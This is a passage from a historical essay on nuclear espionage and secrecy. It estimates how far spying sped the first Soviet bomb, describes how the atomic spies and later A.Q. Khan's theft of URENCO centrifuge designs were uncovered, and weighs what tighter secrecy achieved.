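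But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so advice about enrichment cannot have brought the August 1949 test forward by much. It could have hastened later weapons, and the committee's figure covers those too, because the committee was worried about how soon the Soviets could mount an atomic attack. The committee also counted Pontecorvo, whose spying is unproven, and omitted Hall.

Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb whom Ord cites, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme two years. His main reason is that the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943, 29 months before they would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945. But the project had about 50 people when it began, and Stalin was in no hurry, so a month's notice in 1943 was surely worth less than a month of work in 1948. The Federation of American Scientists also puts the saving at about two years, "according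 to some estimates".

Holloway's figure is the largest. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he wrote that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. He reasoned that the country had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry and competent engineers, and that its physicists had made much progress towards a chain reaction before the German invasion. Those are good reasons to think the Soviets would have succeeded, but they do not by themselves establish when. Holloway later told the Nuclear Museum that very extensive Russian sources on the period became available only after he had finished the book.

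The table shows how long American containment would have lasted without the spies under each estimate, with Holloway's dates set at mid-year.

| Estimate | Months saved | Containment without spies | Share removed by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, for Fuchs alone | 12 to 24 | 61 to 73 months | 20 to 33% |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | at least 18 | at least 67 months | at least 27% |
| Rhodes | 24 | 73 months | 33% |
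| Holloway, if mid-1951 | 22 | 71 months | 31% |
| Holloway, if mid-1952 | 34 | 83 months | 41% |
| Gordin | possibly none | possibly 49 months | possibly none |

By Holloway's estimate, espionage saved the Soviet Union between 16 months, if he meant the first day of 1951, and 40 months, if he meant the last day of 1952. That is 25 to 45 per cent of the time it would have needed without spies. These figures exclude any time saved by the Smyth Report, which the Soviet Union would have had anyway.

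### Time or certainty

Gordin doubts that the theft saved the Soviets much time. They repeatedly checked all the stolen information and adapted it to their own factories, so he thinks it is an open question whether they finished any sooner, though they "surely saved much uncertainty".

Checking an answer is usually quicker than finding one. Suppose a laboratory has four possible methods, only one of which works, and needs six months to try each. Trying them one at a time, it will take 15 months on average to find the right one. A spy's tip cuts this to six months, even though the laboratory still does the whole experiment itself. Kurchatov's hints in seminars must have worked roughly this way. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, thinks such help mattered much more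 than Soviet scientists were willing to admit. But a tip saves no time if the laboratory has enough people to try all four methods at once, or if its director distrusts the tip and orders it to try them all anyway. Beria's parallel laboratories probably reduced the time saved.

A finished design is useless without plutonium, and uranium supplies and industrial capacity largely determined when the plutonium would be ready. If Soviet designers would have finished by then without help, the stolen design did not bring the test forward. Theft would then have saved time only where it helped with reactors and plutonium, and the Smyth Report covered a good part of that just as serious work on the project was beginning. This seems to me the best argument on Gordin's side, although he puts more weight on the need for checking the stolen information. The warning about gun-type bombs could still have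 saved time, because a team that discovered the mistake only when it had plutonium to test would have had to begin the design again while the material sat in storage.

The certainty a theft provides is also hard to separate from the time it saves. If an unaided project had equal chances of finishing in 1949, 1951 or 1953, a theft that guaranteed 1949 would save two years on average, though nothing if the project would have finished that year anyway. A theft that guaranteed 1951 would remove the uncertainty but save no time on average. Gordin's description fits the second theft, but the Soviet case looks more like the first, because the stolen papers mostly ruled out failures and wrong turns, which delay a project.

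Gordin does not offer a date, and in his reply to Schweber and colleagues he says he avoids speculating about how events might have turned out. His argument is a good reason to lower the other estimates, but one to two years still seems the most defensible estimate of the time saved on the first test. Holloway's date of 1952 would be right only if the designers had held up the whole project for a long time, and a saving of zero would be right only if all the checking had taken as long as the original discoveries.

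### Britain and the American forecasts

Britain got much of the same knowledge legitimately, through the scientists it sent to Los Alamos under a 1943 agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill. One of them was Fuchs, who became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, soon after his return in 1946. Britain and the Soviet Union therefore both benefited from what he knew. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, seven years and three months after the Americans and just over three years after the Soviets.

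A British government could not treat its economy as Stalin treated his, and the difference in effort probably explains much of the gap. The comparison shows that a country could have better access than any spy and still take much longer than the Soviets did, though not how long the Soviets would have taken unaided. The Soviets were also slower than the Americans, who had needed three and a half years starting from very little. The Soviets took four years from August 1945, with a stolen design and a published guide. According to Gordin, no country has built its first bomb faster than the Americans did.

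American forecasters mostly expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the probable one. The Soviets tested theirs ten months before the earliest date and 46 months before the probable one. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, calls 1953 the consensus for the earliest probable date, which makes the forecast look a little worse than the CIA's own wording does. In September 1949, after the test, the CIA was still predicting 1951 at the earliest, even as American aircraft were collecting the fallout.

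A few people instead expected a Soviet bomb too soon. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate, suggested two and a half years to Congress in the autumn of 1945, which was more than a year too short. Senator Arthur Vandenberg said perhaps two years that December, then five the following spring.

The forecasters had very little to go on. Truman abolished the wartime intelligence service in September 1945, and the United States had no central agency until it created the CIA two years later. The country had no agents in the Soviet Union, and nobody knew when the Soviet project had begun. Houghton contrasts this with the war, when a single office under Groves had correctly judged that the Germans were far behind. The government then dismantled most of that organisation because it thought it had years to spare. Groves could not fully explain his own forecast because it relied on his hold on the world's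 uranium, which was secret. With no new evidence, people kept predicting that a Soviet bomb was five years away, even as the years passed.

Forecasters also left espionage out of their estimates, and Groves, who knew the most about the leaks, seems not to have considered it. But espionage explains only part of the CIA's 46-month error. If the Soviets would have built a bomb unaided between mid-1951 and mid-1952, as Holloway thought, theft accounts for 22 to 34 of those months, and the CIA's estimate would still have been one to two years too late without any spying.

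### The bomb and the Korean War

A year or two could have mattered a great deal if it changed what Stalin was willing to risk. In 1948 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked him to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin refused because he feared American intervention, but he agreed in 1950. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue in *Spies* that he did so partly because he believed the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that there is a lot of evidence that the bomb was a major motive for the attack, but that this remains unclear without the North Korean archives. He also noted that Stalin had detonated the only bomb he had.

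If the claim is right, the theft did not have to save much time to make a difference. North Korea invaded in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. If the theft saved more than ten months, the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb by then without it. Every estimate in the table except Gordin's is longer than ten months.

The evidence about Stalin's motive is weaker. Gordin himself says Stalin doubted that the bomb had much strategic value, although he understood how highly the Americans rated it. The communists had also won the Chinese civil war in 1949, so the bomb was not the only change since Stalin refused Kim. Schweber and Wellerstein think Gordin attributes too much of the later Cold War to the 1949 test. The surviving documents do not settle the question, because Stalin did not write down his reasons for the major decisions about the bomb.

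## 1945 to 1957: how the spies were found and what tighter secrecy achieved

The first of the atomic spies came to light within days of the war's end. On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, walked out with more than a hundred secret documents. A newspaper and several Canadian officials turned him away, and the police took him in only after Soviet officials had broken into his flat. The documents, which belonged to the GRU, identified Alan Nunn May as one of its sources. May had just returned to London, where British officers watched to see whether he would meet a new Soviet contact. No contact appeared, and they arrested him in March 1946.

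Gouzenko's papers covered only the GRU's work in Canada, so they did not mention the KGB's spies at Los Alamos. But they led Canadian police to arrest Israel Halperin, a mathematician who was never convicted, and the police found Fuchs's name in his address book. They passed the name to the FBI, but nobody followed it up for three years.

### Cables, then confessions

The KGB's own telegrams exposed its spies. Soviet clerks turned each message into digits and then added random digits from a pad whose pages they were supposed to use only once. Nobody can break such a cipher if no page is reused, but in 1942 the makers of the pads printed thousands of pages twice. The US Army codebreakers who began the Venona project in 1943 looked for pairs of messages encrypted with the same page. The work was slow, and they did not read part of a message about the bomb until December 1946, two years after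 it was sent.

A readable message usually gave only a cover name, which investigators then had to match to a person. A memo by the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950), which by then ran the codebreaking, records how they did this for a source called REST, who was described in messages sent between June and November 1944. The FBI and British intelligence compared the details with what they knew of the project's scientists, and in August 1949 they identified him as Fuchs.

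The British would not reveal the cables in court, so they needed a confession. William Skardon of MI5, the British security service, told Fuchs that MI5 was certain he had spied but did not say how it knew. He also let Fuchs think he might keep his job at Harwell. Fuchs denied everything at first but confessed in January 1950, after several interviews. His trial that March took less than two hours and rested on his confession, without which the prosecution would have had almost nothing to present.

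Each confession then provided evidence against the next person. Fuchs and his sister gave the FBI enough information to find Harry Gold, who confessed in May 1950. Gold described a soldier he had met in New Mexico, which led the FBI to David Greenglass in June. Greenglass named Julius Rosenberg, who admitted nothing. A jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in March 1951, largely on the testimony of Greenglass and his wife, and the government executed them in June 1953.

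| Spy | What the Soviets received | When investigators learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Uranium samples and a report, 1945 | September 1945 | Months at most |
| Fuchs | Description of the implosion bomb, June 1945 | August 1949 | 50 months |
| Greenglass | Sketches and notes, June 1945 | June 1950 | 60 months |
| Hall | Report on the plutonium bomb, December 1944 | By August 1950 | Up to 68 months |
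| Seborer | Unknown, probably 1945 | 1955 | About 10 years |

Fuchs first approached the Soviets in late 1941 and went undetected for nearly eight years. Investigators identified him in the same month that the Soviet Union tested its copy of the bomb he had described. His arrest stopped him from passing on anything more from Harwell, but it and the arrests that followed came too late to affect the first Soviet bomb.

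### Why Hall went free

The AFSA memo says that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic spy ring, but it also names two men outside the ring who had supplied atomic information and were still free. Identifying Theodore Hall had taken no detective work, because a cable of 12 November 1944 spelled out his name. The cable also named his friend Saville Sax. Both men were at the University of Chicago when the memo was written, and AFSA explained that the FBI could not arrest them yet because the cables were the only evidence against them.

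The FBI questioned Hall and Sax in 1951, and they admitted nothing. Nobody in custody could testify against Hall, because Gold had never been his courier and Lona Cohen, who had been, had left the country in 1950. Hall and Fuchs had used separate couriers, which made Hall's reports a good check on Fuchs's and now also protected Hall. The American government did not publish the cables until 1995, when Hall was 69.

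Investigators can use a secret source to identify suspects, but they lose the source if they reveal it in court. In 1950 it was reasonable to think that reading Soviet cables might expose many more agents, and that this was worth more than convicting one young physicist. That reasoning helps a spy who does not confess. The cables might not have been enough to convict Hall anyway, because they were fragments of reports by Soviet officers whom no lawyer could cross-examine.

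The secrecy also achieved less than the Americans thought. William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, had told the KGB about the project by 1948. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, learned of it in 1949 when he was posted to Washington. By the time the FBI questioned Hall, Moscow already knew that the Americans were reading its old cables, and the secrecy was still keeping this from American juries. The government never charged Weisband with espionage either, though he spent a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury.

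Keeping the cables secret could hurt a defendant too. Ethel Rosenberg's jury never saw a cable of 27 November 1944 that, according to the memo, said she knew about her husband's work but, because of poor health, did not take part in it. The main evidence that she had taken part was the Greenglasses' testimony that she had typed David's notes, and decades later David said he did not remember her doing so.

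### The Atomic Energy Act and the loyalty checks

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It transferred the bomb from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered almost everything about atomic weapons and fissile material. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even if no official had classified it. The FBI had to investigate people before they could see it, and anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

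The Act also stopped the United States from sharing this information with other countries, including Britain. News of the Canadian spy case had strengthened the members of Congress who wanted a strict law. Most of them did not know Roosevelt had promised Churchill that the two countries would keep working together after the war.

If the cut-off was meant to stop leaks through the British, it came too late. Fuchs had left Los Alamos with what he knew on 15 June 1946, about six weeks before Truman signed the Act. Britain started its own bomb programme in January 1947 and employed him on it. He kept meeting Soviet officers in London until 1949, so the Soviets had a source in that programme as well.

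In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty checks on several million federal employees. The checks exposed none of the spies in the table. A defector exposed one, intercepted cables and the confessions that followed exposed three, and an informant exposed Seborer. The screening did deprive the United States of some of its scientists. The best-known case is Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed building the hydrogen bomb.

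Qian Xuesen was a more damaging loss. He had come from China in 1935 to study, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military on rockets during the war. Officials withdrew his clearance in 1950 because they believed he had belonged to the Communist Party before the war, which he denied. Nobody proved he was a spy. When he tried to leave for China, the government detained him and then kept him under restrictions for five years, partly so his knowledge would go out of date. It deported him in 1955, during talks over American airmen held in China.

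Qian later led China's missile programme. He brought two decades of experience designing rockets and running a laboratory, the kind of tacit knowledge that the Soviet spies had mostly been unable to pass on. He had applied for American citizenship in 1949 and might well have stayed if the government had left him alone. The government acted against him to protect American military technology, but it probably gave China more of that technology than a spy could have.

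### The hydrogen bomb as a test

The hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion, shows what the stricter rules could do. By the time Teller and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in early 1951, Fuchs was in prison, the Act had been in force for four years, and the Americans were much more worried about Soviet spies than they had been during the war.

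| | Atomic bomb | Hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| First American test | July 1945 | 1 November 1952 |
| First Soviet test | August 1949, 49 months later | 22 November 1955, 37 months later |
| First British test | October 1952, 87 months later | 8 November 1957, 60 months later |

Containment was therefore shorter for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb, against both countries. The table is also based on the view most favourable to American secrecy. The Soviets tested a different kind of thermonuclear bomb on 12 August 1953, nine months after the first American test. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes it as about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb and small enough to drop from an aircraft, whereas the American device of 1952 weighed some 80 tons. Carson Mark, a weapons designer at Los Alamos, was willing to call the Soviet device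 a hydrogen bomb ("Well, why not?"), but other American experts denied that it was a true one because designers could not make it much more powerful.

These dates do not prove that tighter secrecy failed, because by 1952 the Soviets had the uranium, reactors and experienced staff they had lacked in 1945, and would have needed less time with or without spies. A better test would compare the time they took with the time they would have taken if they had stolen the 1951 design, but that requires knowing whether they stole it.

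### What Fuchs could have told them

Fuchs did know about the early American work, because in April 1946 he attended a secret conference at Los Alamos, chaired by Teller, that reviewed everything the laboratory had done on the hydrogen bomb. But Teller's approach at the time was wrong. For *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) obtained a partly declassified 1952 memo in which Hans Bethe reported that the calculations of 1950 had shown "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". Bethe added that if the Soviets had followed what Fuchs told them, the Americans should be glad, because it would have wasted the Soviets' time.

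Teller replied that the new design was closer to the old one than Bethe claimed. He also pointed out that Fuchs and von Neumann had worked in 1946 on an idea that later became part of the solution. Teller and Bethe both had a stake in whether Fuchs had given away something valuable. If he had, Oppenheimer and others who had opposed Teller's programme had squandered an American lead, and if he had not, they had been right to be sceptical.

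Russian evidence partly supports each of them. Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence officer, said at a conference in 1996 that he had collected the papers containing this idea from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. The Swedish researcher De Geer heard him speak and saw him show sketches from the papers (*Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, 2018). So the Soviets did have the idea, as Teller feared. But *The Race Accelerates*, by Goncharov, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, reports that Soviet scientists preferred a simpler arrangement, kept Fuchs's as a backup and never analysed it. Goncharov's colleagues found the solution in March and April 1954, six years after the papers arrived. The Americans, who had Fuchs's co-inventor on their side, had overlooked the same idea for nearly five years.

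Bethe was also right about the wasted effort. Soviet theorists spent years on their own version of Teller's failed approach and gave it up only around the end of 1953, after groups at several institutes had helped show that it could not work.

Fuchs's papers may have had more effect on how the Soviets organised the work. When they arrived in 1948, the Soviet government ordered a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was possible and brought in a group under the physicist Igor Tamm. One of its members was Andrei Sakharov, who devised the bomb tested in 1953. But the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb only when prompted by Truman's public announcement, on 31 January 1950, that the United States would continue work on one. A Soviet committee took up the question within four days.

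Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman suggested in a book that a second, unidentified spy gave away the 1951 design. Historians called the book sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in the declassified Soviet documents to support the claim. Even after the Soviets had their own design, they were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way, which they would have known if they had stolen the American one. The Soviet security services also had a strong motive to claim credit once Sakharov had become a prominent dissident.

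The new rules did not prevent every lapse. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a document containing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, as Physics Today's *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* recounts. The FBI never found it, but there is no sign that it reached Moscow.

### Did the tests give it away?

Hirsch and Mathews proposed a different kind of leak. A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris around the world, and its mix of isotopes depends on what happened inside the bomb. They argued that Soviet scientists could have worked out the main idea by analysing debris from the American test of November 1952. Bethe told them he thought this had probably happened, though he couldn't prove it, and that the Soviets would then have needed about three years to build their own bomb.

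The argument has some support. American scientists had learned a good deal about the first Soviet atomic bomb from its fallout. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, expected the 1952 test to help the Soviets in the same way. Bethe said that British scientists had told him they got the idea from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. The United States, which was refusing to share its own design with Britain, had given them the debris because it wanted a second opinion.

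Bethe's timing for Britain doesn't quite fit, though. He thought the British also needed about three years after studying the debris, but their successful test came less than two years after the Soviet one. They already had a programme under way, so this does not rule out his account, but it makes three years look less like a natural interval. Hirsch and Mathews concede that they do not know whether the Soviets used the fallout.

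De Geer had objected on technical grounds in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (1991) that the debris evidence Hirsch and Mathews relied on would not have been enough to reveal the idea. A Russian physics journal translated Hirsch and Mathews's article the same year in the hope that Soviet designers would respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov did so in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), after the authorities had lifted some of the restrictions on what the three could say.

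Goncharov's chronology is harder to reconcile with the fallout theory. In January 1954, fourteen months after the American test, Sakharov and a colleague sent their superiors a memo about a new design that still lacked the decisive idea. They would hardly have left it out if they had already learned it from the debris.

The breakthrough came just after another American test, on 1 March 1954. The explosion was too powerful to have come from either of the approaches the Soviets had been pursuing. They concluded that the Americans had found a method that worked, and only one possibility was left. Within about two months they had the idea. Soviet scientists did analyse fallout from the 1954 tests, which may have helped, but Goncharov's account explains the breakthrough without it. Knowing that the problem had a solution, and which solutions to rule out, could have been enough for people who had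 worked on it for years.

On this evidence, the Americans seem to have kept the 1951 design from spies, but the Soviets arrived at it about three years later. American tests were probably a more important source of information for them than spies. Bush had wanted to postpone the first test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests. Each side could have checked compliance by watching for the other's explosions. A ban might have lengthened the containment time, but it would also have left the American design untested.

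Britain got its hydrogen bomb in November 1957 without access to the American design. Eight months later, the United States signed an agreement to share nuclear weapons information with Britain again.

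## 1954 to 1998: how Khan took centrifuge designs and Pakistan built its plant

The centrifuges that Khan copied drew heavily on work that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, did as a Soviet prisoner. Soviet forces captured him at the end of the Second World War, and from 1946 he worked at an institute in Sukhumi under the German physicist Max Steenbeck. The Manhattan Project had dropped centrifuges partly because they kept breaking down, and Zippe and Steenbeck began to solve that problem. Zippe returned to the West in 1956. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he realised at a conference the next year how advanced his Soviet team's machine was, and he patented it. From 1958 to 1960 he worked on it at the University of Virginia in an unclassified project. The Soviet Union lost its lead by letting an expert go home, much as the United States lost Qian Xuesen's knowledge of rockets.

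American officials had been uneasy about centrifuges even before Zippe's release. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three of them from a West German firm, and the State Department opposed the sale, which needed approval from the Allied occupation authorities. Burr (2015) points out in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that those machines would have taken many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Zippe's design was more worrying. Marshall (1959), the Atomic Energy Commission's head of classification, argued for secrecy in the memo *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* because an "unfriendly nation" could otherwise get a way to enrich uranium that used little energy.

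In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated how long other countries would need to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. It gave about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden and six and a half for one such as Brazil. A country with very little industry, such as Egypt, would need about eight years and an industrial country's help.

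John McCone, the commission's chairman, doubted that secrecy would work, since a country like Switzerland could develop the machine by itself. But he thought secrecy was "worth trying". British experts warned that published research was already good enough for someone to build an inefficient centrifuge that could produce bomb material. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands still agreed in 1960 and 1961 to classify their work. News of the talks leaked, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page, which drew attention to the centrifuge. In late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for information about nuclear weapons.

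Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands wanted their own centrifuge industry because the United States had a near monopoly on enriched uranium, and they did not want to depend on it for reactor fuel. On 4 March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, under which they developed centrifuges together and founded URENCO in 1971. The three governments have to agree on every decision of the treaty's Joint Committee (Hibbs and Rengifo 2013, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*). But building an industry made secrecy harder, because URENCO and its national partners relied on outside contractors who needed some of the secret designs.

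### Khan's job at FDO

Khan grew up in Bhopal, India, and moved to Pakistan at 16. He studied in West Berlin and Delft and took a doctorate in metallurgy at Leuven, Belgium. He was still in Europe in December 1971, when India defeated Pakistan and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. He felt the defeat as a personal humiliation. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for UCN, the Dutch partner in URENCO. A fellow student from Delft ran FDO's metallurgy department.

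According to Albright's *Peddling Peril*, a history of the nuclear black market, FDO broke URENCO's rules by hiring Khan. The Joint Committee had to approve anyone from outside the three countries who would see secret centrifuge information. FDO avoided asking by estimating that he would see only less sensitive material. His supporters told UCN's security officers that he wanted to settle in the West, and nobody checked whether he had applied for citizenship. The BVD, the Dutch security service, found nothing against him.

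According to Albright, Khan's official clearance covered only low-level Dutch information. A British government file summarised in NonProArchive's *Part 1* gives his clearance as "restricted" on one page and "secret" on another. British officials also recorded that the Dutch forced a security officer to retire for not telling the Joint Committee about Khan.

The limits made little difference. Within a week of starting work, Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, which he had no clearance to enter, and his employers let him return many times. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, dates his most important assignment to late 1974, when he spent 16 days translating documents about German centrifuges into Dutch. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that UCN was "in a hurry" to set up the German machine. Khan worked in a restricted building at Almelo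 known as the "brain box", where people saw him carrying a writing pad. He also took documents home, and FDO let his wife translate some of them although she had no clearance.

At Los Alamos, Fuchs saw work from different compartments because his job as a theorist required it. Khan was a metallurgist, and he saw the German centrifuge designs because he was helpful, spoke the right languages and was already in the building. His colleagues liked him, and he brought them small presents from his holidays in Pakistan.

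### When he began to spy

Nobody has established when Khan decided to pass on what he saw. India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, and that September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help. Bhutto noted in the margin, "He seems to be talking sense," and sent the letter to Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation), who headed the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC). A.Q. Khan met both men when he went home for Christmas. In January 1975 Munir Khan recommended a secret centrifuge programme.

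Some URENCO officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited Khan earlier than this. Their one piece of evidence was that a UCN employee who visited suppliers in Germany and Switzerland in 1974 found that Khan had already been there asking questions. The employee assumed that FDO had its own centrifuge project. We don't know the month, so we can't tell whether Khan made these visits before or after the Indian test. Dutch investigators thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him, and British officials saw no reason to believe he had collected information for Pakistan before 1975.

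If he did change his mind in 1974, a better background check in 1972 would not have caught him. A new check after the Indian test might have, or at least made UCN hesitate before giving him the German documents. By Laufer's dates, he had already offered his services to Bhutto by the time he translated them.

Throughout 1975 Khan took packets of drawings home and supplied secret information to S.A. Butt, an official at the Pakistani embassy in Brussels who was buying equipment for the new programme. Visitors from Pakistani embassies came to Khan's house. In Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, neighbours recalled a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates.

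### The warnings

The suppliers noticed before the security services did. In August 1975 Butt asked an American-owned manufacturer about equipment that another firm had designed specially for URENCO, and the manufacturer reported the enquiry. That autumn a French company recognised that an order from the embassy drew on a UCN report. At a trade fair in Basel in October, UCN staff heard Khan asking their suppliers suspicious questions.

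An official at the Dutch economics ministry told the minister, Ruud Lubbers, that he seemed to have found a spy. Lubbers decided against an immediate arrest. He later said that he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment, to be honest" and had worried that American or Japanese competitors would get URENCO's secrets. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, and the BVD followed him but found no clear evidence of espionage. On 15 December Khan left for Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday. He resigned by letter in January, and FDO sent him a testimonial wishing him luck.

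Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO and a colleague of Khan's, had also tried to raise the alarm. He later told Dutch officials that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an internal review of how the state had treated him, accepts that Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 to report a foreign colleague, but could not establish whether he named Khan. In September 1976 he described his suspicions in detail to the directors, with a BVD officer present.

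By then Khan had been gone for nine months. He had already asked Veerman by letter to empty his filing cabinet and give the contents to his wife, which Veerman refused to do. In mid-1977 Khan wrote again to ask for photographs of secret items. Veerman showed this letter to FDO's management, and he later told the BVD that a director had suggested burning it because it could be dangerous for the company. FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman that October and did so in July 1978, citing a shortage of work. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that his warnings had led to his dismissal. Veerman died in February 2021.

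Veerman also said that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times and pressured him to keep quiet. The ministry found records of three BVD interviews and one with the police. It was examining a complaint against the state, so it had an interest in finding few interviews, and much of the paperwork was gone. But Dirk van Delft, who wrote a sympathetic book about Veerman, also found that Veerman's account changed over the years. Van Delft doubts that listening to Veerman would have been enough to stop Khan, but thinks better work by the BVD could have stopped him. The anonymous calls were hard to act on, and by the time Veerman spoke openly, Khan was out of reach. Taking Veerman seriously in 1976 could still have made it harder for Khan to keep getting information and equipment from the Netherlands.

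UCN received at least one more warning of this kind. Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's from Delft, had worked for a company that supplied UCN. He had a suitcase of centrifuge drawings with him when he told his former boss, Nico Zondag, that he was now advising Khan. Zondag recalls in *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) that he reported this to UCN's security staff, who asked why he didn't go to Pakistan with Slebos and grab the suitcase.

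### The inquiry and the trial

The Dutch government only began investigating what Khan could have taken in 1979, and it took about four years to tell its URENCO partners about the breach. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, complained to her Dutch counterpart in December 1979. Hansard (1980) records that the Labour MP Tam Dalyell repeatedly asked her in the House of Commons why Britain had learned so late. She answered that she had a confidential copy of the Dutch report and could not discuss it.

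A group of officials from several Dutch ministries had completed this report in October 1979, and parliament received a public version the following February. The officials said they could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or given them to a foreign power. They did think it plausible that Pakistan had got sensitive knowledge through him and that this had saved it considerable time in setting up a pilot plant, but they did not say how much.

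Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site on the history of nuclear power, reports that the officials had concluded by July 1979 that Khan had got hold of parts of the 4-M, the most advanced Dutch centrifuge at the time. The public version also omitted this conclusion, and Parliament did not hear about it until a radio programme obtained the secret report in 2005.

On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. The case concerned only two letters in which he asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts, according to the Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade's *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005). An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because Khan had not received a proper summons. The prosecutors gave up because they could neither serve a summons on him in Pakistan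 nor recover the documents he had taken there. No court ever ruled on whether he had copied drawings at FDO.

### Did the CIA protect him?

In 2005 Lubbers, who became prime minister in 1982, offered another explanation for the Dutch failure. He said the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so the agency could follow him and find his network, and had pressed them again in the 1980s not to renew the prosecution. The *New York Times* had reported in December 2004 that the CIA twice kept the Dutch from arresting him. Laufer also lists two such requests, but places them in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which would be after Khan had left.

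The evidence for the claim about 1975 is weak. The CIA's station chief in the Netherlands at the time told Albright that he had not known Khan's name and that the BVD had never briefed him about the case. He had a reason to deny a CIA request, and Lubbers had a reason to blame Washington. But Lubbers also said he saw Khan as a commercial problem, which is hard to reconcile with an American request to track a nuclear network. Senior American officials were stunned to learn of Pakistan's centrifuge project in 1978. Even if the CIA made a request, it may have changed little, because the BVD had found no clear evidence on which to arrest Khan.

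A later request is easier to believe. Albright accepts that the CIA let Khan operate in the 1980s and 1990s to learn more about what he was doing. Khan lived in Pakistan by then, but he visited the Netherlands several times after 1975, so the Dutch had chances to detain him.

The court's file on Khan has since disappeared, and a senior Amsterdam judge suggested the CIA might have taken it. Government archive inspectors thought it more likely that the court had destroyed the file under the normal rules, though they could not rule out that someone had borrowed and never returned it.

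### What he took

Albright writes that Khan had detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges and one German model, and some knowledge of the more advanced machines that came next. Laufer writes that Khan also had a list of contacts at nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

Khan and the Pakistani government denied that he had stolen anything and said he had developed Pakistan's centrifuges from general information. The French company's discovery in 1975 is hard to reconcile with that account, and so is the equipment that inspectors found decades later in Iran, one of the countries that Khan's network supplied. In January 2004 Dutch ministers conceded that this equipment was URENCO technology from the 1970s.

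Experts disagree about which machine Pakistan copied first. Laufer traces its first model to a German design, whereas Albright says PAEC chose a Dutch one because it was easier to build. Both designs came from URENCO. An official who had investigated the centrifuges in Libya and Iran said in 2005 that their "finger prints" were Dutch. NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* (2011) warns that public sources on the programme often contradict each other.

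The supplier contacts may have been as useful as the drawings. Pakistan's industry could not produce the special metals that centrifuges need or make the parts precisely enough. Pakistan needed the drawings to know what to order and the contacts to know which firms could make it. Khan had both, and he had visited several of the firms on URENCO's behalf, so some of their staff already knew him.

Buying parts also avoided much of the problem of tacit knowledge. Machinists in Pakistan did not have to learn a skill that European machinists already had if Pakistan could buy the finished part. The Soviet Union had stolen designs and then forced its own factories to catch up, but Pakistan did not have the factories, so it used those of other countries. Khan later wrote that building up the industry at home would have "cost an enormous amount of time", and that he was sure the project would have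 been abandoned early on.

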